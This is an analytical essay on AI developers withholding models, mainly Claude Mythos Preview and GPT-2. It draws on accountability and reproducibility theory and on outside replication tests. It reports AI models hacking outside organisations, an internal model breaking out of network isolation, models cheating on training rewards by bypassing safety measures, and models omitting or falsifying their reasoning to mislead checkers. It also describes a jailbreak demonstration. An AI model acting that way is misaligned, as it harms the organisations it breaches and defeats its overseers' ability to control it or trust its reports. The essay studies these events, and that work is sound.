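# Withholding AI models, public accountability and scientific reproducibility

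## What is withheld, and what do accountability and reproducibility ask for?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Most of the 240-odd pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model cover the company's reasons and test results, but nobody outside Anthropic and the groups it had selected could rerun those tests.

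To withhold a model is to keep it, or parts of it, from people who would otherwise get it. Developers often do this for ordinary commercial reasons. Withholding raises harder questions when a developer acts on the danger claim, which is that releasing a given model would cause serious harm, because the developer is then choosing on the public's behalf while keeping most of the evidence. Accountability means that people who hold power over others should answer for how they use it, and reproducibility means that people who report findings should let others check them. Few people would dispute either principle, but each has more precise versions, and how badly a withheld model violates them depends a good deal on which version is meant.

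### The parts of a model, and the people kept out

A developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Other parts include the code, the training data and the test materials, meaning the questions, scoring scripts and transcripts behind the published test results. A developer can also keep secret its reasons for withholding something, or that the model exists at all.

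*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper by Solaiman at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, groups the parts of an AI system by what outsiders can do with them. Some parts give access to the model itself. Others help outsiders analyze risk, such as the training data, evaluation results, and facts about the workers whose feedback shaped the model. A third group, including the training code and configuration settings, helps them rebuild the model. The groups overlap, because rebuilding the same model also requires all of its original training data. Developers may withhold material for risk analysis to protect privacy or intellectual property, and training code to hinder competitors or prevent misuse. The risk of harm therefore justifies withholding some parts much better than others. Fear of hackers is a reason to guard the weights, but it is hard to see how it could justify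 withholding information about who rated the model's answers.

Anthropic published its reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, along with many results, but it did not release the weights and described the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also withheld much of what the model had found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, described a few software flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many others it gave a hash commitment, a short published code that lets anyone check, once a secret document is revealed, that it has not been changed. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the selected organisations also had to keep their findings inside the programme until Anthropic changed the terms in May.

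It also matters whom a model is withheld from. Roughly 50 organisations had access at the start, and Anthropic added about 150 in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Government bodies and other outside groups had tested the model before the announcement. JPMorganChase therefore had the model, while a security laboratory that was not on the list had only the system card. The people left out include criminals, but also competitors, paying customers, journalists and academics who would like to repeat an experiment. The claim that criminals would use the model to do harm is a direct reason to exclude criminals. To exclude academics as well, a developer needs a further premise, for instance that it cannot tell the two groups apart, or that whatever it gives to one will reach the other. The second premise has some support. Solaiman notes that researchers share downloadable models with one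 another, and that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered the model on its own servers.

### From open weights to internal-only models

Solaiman placed the generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 on a scale of six levels. From the open end to the closed, they are:

| Level | What an outsider gets | Examples, by original release |
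|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |
| Downloadable | Weights to run independently, with other parts missing | OPT |
| Cloud or API access | Queries from the outsider's own software, sometimes more | GPT-3 |
| Hosted access | A page or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney, DALL·E 2 |
| Staged release | Larger or fuller versions, one after another | GPT-2, Stable Diffusion |
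| Fully closed | At most an announcement, a paper and chosen samples | Gopher, Imagen |

Outsiders can audit a model more thoroughly when access is more open, but the developer has less control over it. In a chat window, users can do little more than enter text and read the output. An API (application programming interface, a connection through which one program calls another) allows systematic testing and sometimes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Outsiders used GPT-3's API to work out the sizes of its several versions. Researchers can do much more with a downloaded model, but users can also remove its safety filters, and the developer will probably never find out.

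Restricted access means release only to selected users, under conditions set by the developer or a government. It has no row in the table because it can apply to a web page, an API or a download. Glasswing partners reached Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API and the large cloud providers, much as a customer reaches any commercial model, but only selected partners had access and the terms confined use to cybersecurity. A related term, structured access, means giving outsiders controlled use of a model, at a chosen level of access, without handing it over. One tester might be allowed only to query the model, another to fine-tune it, and a third to use a version without safeguards.

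An internal-only model, at the closed end of the range, is one that its developer uses but offers to nobody outside. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to using exclusivity as the criterion, because it leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company and are also on sale. They focus instead on "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. Their objection is fair when considering what could go wrong inside the company, but exclusivity still matters most for who can check anything, since a model on sale is at least open to some testing. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), observe that the public usually learns what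 a model can do at about the time of its outside release, and that nobody outside can tell whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way. At the very end of Solaiman's scale, only a select group within the company knows that the system exists, so outsiders do not know to ask about it.

Some obstacles to outside checking would remain even if every developer published its weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a part of a system available, from access, which depends on money and hardware, on technical usability, and on how useful the part is once someone has it. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running the model even at reduced precision takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, excluding servers. A university group without that budget can download the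 weights but cannot run the model. Closed models have a different drawback for science, because the company behind an API can change the model without notice, whereas a local copy stays the same.

The access a developer allows can also change over time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards.

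### What makes an actor accountable

"Accountability" is often used to mean openness, or decent conduct generally. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a much narrower definition. On his definition, an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its explanation, and the actor may face consequences.

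Under this definition, a press release does not count because it goes to nobody in particular, while an account must go to a specific forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The organisation must also feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to tell whatever story it likes, although Bovens allows that the obligation may be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes the possibility of them because without it he sees no difference between being held to account and volunteering information. But bad publicity can be enough, and the forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman exposes a failing and leaves parliament to apply the pressure.

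It follows that transparency is not yet accountability. Published documents give forums something to work with, but no forum need ever pick them up.

Bovens distinguishes five kinds of forum. Political accountability is owed to voters, parliaments and, increasingly, the media; legal accountability to courts; administrative accountability to auditors and inspectors; professional accountability to peers; and social accountability to interest groups and the public at large. He has doubts about the social kind because its forums often lack the power to judge and sanction. The forums also apply different standards. A court wants to know whether a company broke the law, and a security researcher whether the benchmark score is right, so a developer may satisfy one and give the other nothing. Forums have trouble finding out who inside an organisation made a decision, and courts often avoid this problem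 by treating the organisation itself as the actor, which seems the natural approach with an AI company.

Bovens's definition can be applied to a private developer, although he was writing about public bodies, chiefly those of the European Union, and no minister oversees a private developer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which it reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, contains both explanation and justification. Anthropic had some obligation to provide them, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, requires a published discussion whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. But the card is addressed to anyone who reads it, and publication gives no reader a right to an answer. Anthropic also states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold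 the model, so an outside body judging that decision would need its own standard.

Bovens's forum can question the adequacy of the information it receives, but it would also need some way to check the answers. If they all come from the same company, further questions only produce further assertions. Accountability here overlaps with reproducibility, because scientists also demand results that others can confirm.

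### Reproducibility, replication and output checking

Disciplines use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), by a National Academies committee that the US Congress requested, defines both terms for all fields. Reproducibility means consistent computational results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. The committee expects reproduced computations to agree almost to the last bit in many cases, whereas replication is a matter of degree.

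For AI, the model must be added to the things held constant. Reproducibility then means getting the same result again from the same model, data, code and method, and replication means testing the same claim with a new study, possibly with a different model or different data. Repeating a model's training takes the full data, the code and a great deal of computing. Repeating a test of the finished model takes only the model, or steady access to it, along with the questions, settings and scoring method. Solaiman's "components for replication" concern repeating the training, which the committee would count as reproduction. A developer that withholds both the weights and the data prevents others from repeating the training, and if it offers no interface, it prevents them from repeating the tests too.

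The National Academies ask researchers to share their data, methods and computational environment, and also the intermediate results and outputs of any steps that involve chance and can't be repeated exactly. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so this last requirement matters for almost any test of one. But the same recommendation makes an exception where "nonpublic data policies" restrict the information. A developer that withholds a model because it considers the model dangerous could appeal to the spirit of that exception. That would excuse the developer from sharing, but it would not help readers confirm the result.

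Researchers can try to replicate a finding without the withheld model, but a failed attempt would be hard to interpret. For example, if a developer claims that language models can now find serious flaws in well-tested software, another team can test this with its own model. Success would support the general claim. If the attempt fails, the developer may have exaggerated, or the second team's model may simply be weaker. The Academies warn that a failed replication always calls for further work to find out why it failed, and much of that work cannot be done without access to the withheld model.

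Output checking means verifying a result, such as a mathematical proof or a software bug, without access to the model that produced it. The Academies' pair of terms does not cover this kind of verification. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since repaired it, but anyone with an older copy of OpenBSD can test whether the flaw is real, regardless of whether a person or a machine found it. Anthropic also says that the model found nearly all such flaws without human steering, but examining the bug cannot confirm this because the claim is about how the work was done.

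### Dangerous truths, and secrets with a deadline

The case for secrecy can be stated in terms from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, since showing that something is possible may lead a capable person to attempt it. A warning can also be hazardous if it draws attention to facts already in print. A list of unrepaired software flaws is a data hazard. Announcing that a model can find thousands of them is arguably an idea hazard, which means that a developer takes some risk even in explaining to the public why it considers its model dangerous. Secrecy is risky too, because, as Bostrom remarks, clumsy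 attempts to suppress a secret tend to advertise it.

The term "information hazard" is broad. Bostrom's catalogue also includes embarrassment and the risk that a competitor learns a firm's trade secrets, so a company can truthfully call something an information hazard when the only party in danger is the company itself. Bostrom says he is only cataloguing these harms, and he does not weigh them against the benefits of openness. A danger claim, that releasing a particular model would cause serious harm, is narrower and needs evidence beyond the label.

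Computer security uses coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a compromise between publishing a software flaw before there is a repair, which helps attackers, and never publishing it, which leaves users unaware of their risks. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maintainer first and the public after a set period. CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, describes the steps: the finder reports the flaw, the maintainer (the "vendor", in the guide's terms) confirms it and prepares a repair, the public hears of both, and users install the repair. An outside coordinator can step in if the parties disagree or one of them stops replying.

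Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) gives typical time limits. Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or once a repair exists, whichever comes first, and then generally waits another 45 days before publishing the full technical account. For critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target for a repair is seven days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules for flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software. The practice is under some strain, because Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosed flaws on its public dashboard by 2 November 2026 and knew of repairs for only 629, about one in eight.

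The rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities do not carry over directly to withheld models, because two things are missing. A software flaw has a maintainer who holds the software and can confirm the report independently, but a withheld model has no such second party unless the developer or a law appoints one. Secrecy about a software flaw also ends on a default date, while a withheld model has no such date unless the developer sets one.

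### The problem as an argument

With these terms the central difficulty fits into a few lines.

1. A developer is justified in withholding a model as dangerous only if its danger claim is true.
2. The developer is an interested party, so its danger claim needs an independent test.
3. An independent test of what a model can do needs access to the model.
4. Withholding removes that access.
5. Therefore, when a developer withholds a model as dangerous, outsiders cannot establish that it is justified in doing so.

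Without access to the model, outsiders cannot confirm the developer's claim that it is dangerous, though the claim may be true. Critics who dismiss the claim as marketing cannot confirm their view either, because they have not tested the model. The problem is awkward because the danger, if real, is also a reason to refuse outsiders the access they need to confirm it.

The first premise may be too strict. A developer has to decide before anyone can be certain, so a well-founded belief in the danger may be enough, though theories of justified secrecy differ on how much is enough. But outsiders would still need evidence to judge whether the belief was well founded, so weakening the premise doesn't affect the rest of the argument. The premise also states only a necessary condition. Even if the danger claim is true, withholding the model might not be justified if, say, equally capable models were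 already on general sale.

The interest in the second premise can favor either releasing a model or withholding it. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it also tells the world that it has built something extraordinary. It may still charge the users it admits. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Such interests are the ordinary reason companies have outsiders audit their accounts, and they aren't evidence of bad faith.

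The possible solutions address different parts of the problem. Outsiders might test the withheld model's published outputs, or comparable models that anyone can use, instead of the model itself. Trusted inspectors might examine the model on behalf of people who aren't allowed to, so that it could be withheld from the public and still be judged independently. Cryptographers have methods for proving a statement about a secret without revealing the secret. A developer could also make a weaker claim that takes less testing, for example that its model found these particular flaws. Or it could offer only transparency in rationale, which means publishing the reasons for its decision but not the process or evidence behind them.

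## Which models have been withheld, and on what grounds?

Companies train many models that they never release, usually without telling anyone. The table lists the main cases in which a developer or a government kept a language model from the public and cited safety or security. All of these cases except GPT-2 date from 2026.

| Date | Model | Who could not get what | Stated reason | What came out instead | How the restriction ended |
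|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The public could not get the larger versions | Misuse for fake news, impersonation and spam | A paper, samples and the smallest version | OpenAI released larger versions in stages, the full one in November |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Nobody but selected organisations could use the model | Misuse for hacking | A system card, a technical account and hash commitments | Anthropic put a safeguarded model of the same class on sale on 9 June |
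| 16 April 2026 | GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Nobody but approved organisations could use the model | Misuse of biological knowledge | An announcement | No end date at launch |
| 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The order shut out foreign nationals; Anthropic shut out all customers | Government order citing national security | Anthropic's account of the order | Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations on 26 June, Fable 5 later |
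| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Nobody but about 20 approved customers could use the model | Government request, plus OpenAI's own uncertainty about risks | A statement on abilities and safeguards | OpenAI called the limit temporary and planned a wider release within weeks |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Nobody outside could use the model | The model's own conduct | A statement of the reason | OpenAI shelved the release |
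| 30 November 2026 | New Claude models, unnamed (Anthropic) | The public could not get them | Safeguards too weak against misuse | An essay by the chief executive | Still in force when announced |

### Misuse by other people

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a text from a short prompt. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news stories, impersonate others online and write spam. It released the larger versions in stages to give people time to study each one before a stronger one arrived. Intermediate sizes came out in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

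Seven years later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for a similar reason, though the concern was hacking rather than propaganda. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser, and the researchers asked each model to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working attack the next morning. The engineers' experience is probably the stronger argument against release, because a tool that helps only experts adds few new attackers.

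Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-hunting software did. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in the meantime so that the maintainers of important software could begin repairs before comparable models became widely available. By this reasoning, the restriction is temporary and ends when other companies sell similar models.

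OpenAI could publish samples of GPT-2's prose because a page of it did no harm by itself. Anthropic withheld most of its model's results along with the model, since a single working exploit can do a great deal of harm. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The company promised to replace each of its hash commitments with the full document by the end of its usual disclosure period.

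OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, nine days after the Mythos announcement and offered it from the start only to organisations it had approved. The worry about such models is that knowledge useful for designing medicines can also help someone make a biological weapon.

In June Anthropic narrowed what it withheld. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes two new models, Fable 5 for all users and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only. Both use the same underlying model, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. Anyone could now test much of what the model could do, and only the version with fewer safeguards remained restricted. This arrangement fits well with a concern about misuse, since safeguards exist to stop users with bad intentions.

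### Government orders

The arrangement lasted three days. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

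Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. The company believed that somebody had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

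Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but it did not claim that its safeguards were perfect. It said that every model in the industry has narrower jailbreaks. The government's standard would therefore halt nearly all new releases if it were applied to every company. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

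Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order. The government's case is harder to weigh because its letter did not explain it, but officials had grown more concerned about such models since Anthropic's own warnings in the spring. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though he granted that there was some truth in the warning. Anthropic had called one model dangerous to justify restricting it, and two months later that claim was part of the background to a government decision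 against the next model.

The administration then said that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. In *AI #173*, the commentator thezvi called this impossible, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding insecure code, and no filter can separate the two skills so finely. By his own account, however, Anthropic could have complied by removing much of Fable's ability to write code, though few customers would have wanted the resulting model.

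On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, TechCentral reported, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government was relying on the users it had approved. Fable 5 was built for the general public, so its safety depended on its safeguards. It returned later, and by the end of November Anthropic had updated both models.

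Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At first, only about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration could use it, and OpenAI did not name them. An executive order earlier that month had created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not yet worked out the details. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand.

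It is unclear whether OpenAI itself thought the model too dangerous for a full release. It said publicly that Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it also said that the model might carry unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI did not say in its statement how long it would have waited if nobody had asked it to.

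Outsiders can learn from an order who made the decision, but not necessarily what the danger is. In both June cases the danger seems to have been misuse again, mainly hacking. But a developer cannot fully explain a decision someone else made, and Anthropic was partly guessing at the government's reasons. Anyone who wants an explanation has to get it from the government, and whether they can demand one depends partly on the legal powers behind the order.

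### The model's own conduct

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on different grounds. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The concern was whether the model stayed within what its users had authorised and accurately told them what it had done.

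Outside researchers approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but had little information to judge it by. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" or "authorisation". He took them to mean that asking a model to reach a goal does not permit it to do whatever might help. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no maker should sell. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

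The reason for withholding a model determines which restrictions can work. Misuse requires a user who means harm or is very careless, so a developer can let a bank's security team or an inspector see a dangerous hacking model at modest risk. Choosing users carefully helps much less if the model itself exceeds its instructions. An honest employee may give it an ordinary task and find that it has broken into somebody's server while doing it. The people who train and test a model are its first users, so they face this risk before anyone outside does.

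Before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, AI models had already hacked outside organisations. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Mills (2026) writes in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article, that unreleased models were responsible. Keeping them from the public had therefore not protected Hugging Face. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it had discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

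OpenAI also later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the barriers that isolated it from outside networks. It disclosed those dates on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The company now requires the environments where it trains its most advanced models to have no internet connection.

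Misuse and misconduct by the model can draw on the same ability. The attack on Hugging Face exploited a previously unknown flaw, as Anthropic feared criminals would do with Mythos Preview. But ending a restriction requires different evidence for each danger. To address misuse, a developer can strengthen its safeguards, vet its users or wait for maintainers to repair the flaws, and outsiders can see at least some of this. To address misconduct, it has to show that the model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. An outside inspector could help, but the developer would have to contain the model during the inspection, and it may be withholding the model because it cannot do that reliably.

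### The debate over internal-only models

On 24 November Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing their strongest models. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the discussions. They said that the companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models (the most advanced ones) for internal use. Some people wanted to stop training new models entirely, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

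The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at collecting the reward by cheating, which may mean bypassing a safety measure. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes left their reasoning out or produced a misleading version that satisfied the people checking it.

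This is decent evidence that the debate was going on, but weaker evidence about the models. Mills identified neither the sources nor the tests, and people who want their employer to change course may describe the problem at its worst. But more than two dozen sources is a lot, and neither company denied the debate in the replies Axios printed. Neither had announced a decision to stop releasing models, as unwire.hk also pointed out.

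OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Anthropic's point is sound, though it applies to some dangers more than others. Restricting a model to internal use protects fairly well against criminal misuse, provided that nobody steals the weights. It protects poorly against a model that deceives its supervisors, because they work inside the company. It may even increase that risk if the company uses the model heavily in its own research while customers and independent testers have no chance to notice a problem.

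*Beware delaying public deployment*, from the newsletter AI Futures Notes, also argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand it and respond. The authors are particularly concerned with systems able to take power from people. Outsiders who wait to intervene until a company wants to release such a system will probably be too late. This argument is about likely consequences, and someone who thinks release is the greater danger could accept the part about public knowledge and still prefer to keep the model internal.

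The companies could also offer limited products for business, science or mathematics without releasing the full model, according to the Axios report cited in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Outsiders would then see some of what the model could do, but only in fields the developer chose. They would learn much less about how it behaves with more freedom to act, which is when the reported problems occurred.

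Members of Congress reacted quickly to the article. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year before acting. A legislature is one of Bovens's accountability forums, but here it was reacting to a leak about models it could not examine.

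### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back models of its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures caught up. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported more narrowly that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Neither report names a model, whereas in April the public had a name and a long system card.

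Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay that gives two main purposes for the delay, which are to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. According to the passage, no safety or security incident prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. This does not withhold a model, since the model does not exist yet, but it shows that Anthropic treats the dangers as beginning well before release.

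Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came while Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its allies. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading does not prove that investors were rewarding caution. Amodei described the postponed launches as "costly delays". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

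Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls the rule experimental, and Amodei wants legislation to extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the process by which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. Like OpenAI's September pause, the rule restricts what a developer does with its own model, so it addresses a danger that remains when a model is kept internal. Customers could not tell if Anthropic broke the rule, but the independent evaluators it has begun to admit might, because they have access much like an employee's.

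## Can outsiders test the claim that a model is too dangerous to release?

A developer that calls a model too dangerous to release is claiming that the model can do something harmful, and assuming that people who want to do harm could not easily get the same ability elsewhere and that existing defences would not stop them if they had it. Outsiders without the model can't measure its abilities directly, but they can give the same tasks to models they already have. Most tests made without a developer's permission work this way, so they mainly check whether other models have the same abilities.

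### Rebuilding GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models* but released only a small version, and called this limited release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Later that year, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version, Gokaslan, Cohen and two colleagues at Brown University announced that they had trained a model of the same size, and they put its weights online. Their post, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

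The Brown group's rebuild of GPT-2 showed that OpenAI couldn't keep the ability away from other people, but it did little to test whether the ability was dangerous. A copy would be as useful to a spammer as the original, so if OpenAI was right about the danger, the group had just released something dangerous.

OpenAI gathered evidence about the danger by releasing smaller versions of GPT-2 and watching how people used them. In August 2019 it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the half-size version could change the plan. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of misuse and no sign that anyone had written code or instructions for it. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

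Watching how people use a released model comes closer to testing a danger claim than rebuilding the model does. But spammers don't report their methods, and a developer that finds misuse after publishing the weights cannot take them back. Finding little misuse is also hard to interpret, because GPT-2 may simply have been too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought that misuse would become more likely as the text grew more reliable and coherent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

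### Looking for the same flaws with other models

Nobody outside Anthropic could rebuild Claude Mythos Preview in a few weeks. But Anthropic had described several flaws that the model found and maintainers had since repaired, so anyone could test whether other models found the same flaws in the old code. The most prominent was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let an outsider take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found the flaw and built a working attack without human help.

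In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports a test by his company, AISLE. Its researchers gave eight small or cheap models, most with open weights, only the flawed FreeBSD function, a short block of code that does one job. Each model got a single prompt and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens, a small fraction of the price of Mythos Preview.

The prompt helped the models a good deal by describing the function's purpose and identifying the value that came from outside the machine. Only one of the eight models worked out the full explanation of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which takes subtler reasoning, although the prompt had directed them to the operation that went wrong. One model that had correctly assessed the FreeBSD flaw called the OpenBSD code "robust".

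A reader then noticed that one of AISLE's models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after maintainers had repaired it. Fort reran six of the models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the original code every time. On the repaired code, three reported a flaw in every run, and only one gave the right answer all three times. This greatly weakens the original result, since a program that always reported a flaw would also have scored eight out of eight.

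Fort took the false alarms as support for his main thesis that the advantage in this work comes from the system around a model, including the steps that check its answers, rather than from the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, but Fort published the full transcripts and said that the test did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. No model produced a complete and correct finding in eight attempts per flaw. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. Semgrep objected that AISLE had described how the flaws worked before asking models to find them, which is a fair criticism of the OpenBSD prompt but a somewhat harsh one of the FreeBSD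 prompt.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a third design. Vidoc ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both commercially available, in a free coding tool. The model first split a file into sections, then a separate copy examined each section and could look up other files. Besides the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, Vidoc tested the models on three others. Both models found the flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs, but had only partial success with the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

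| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
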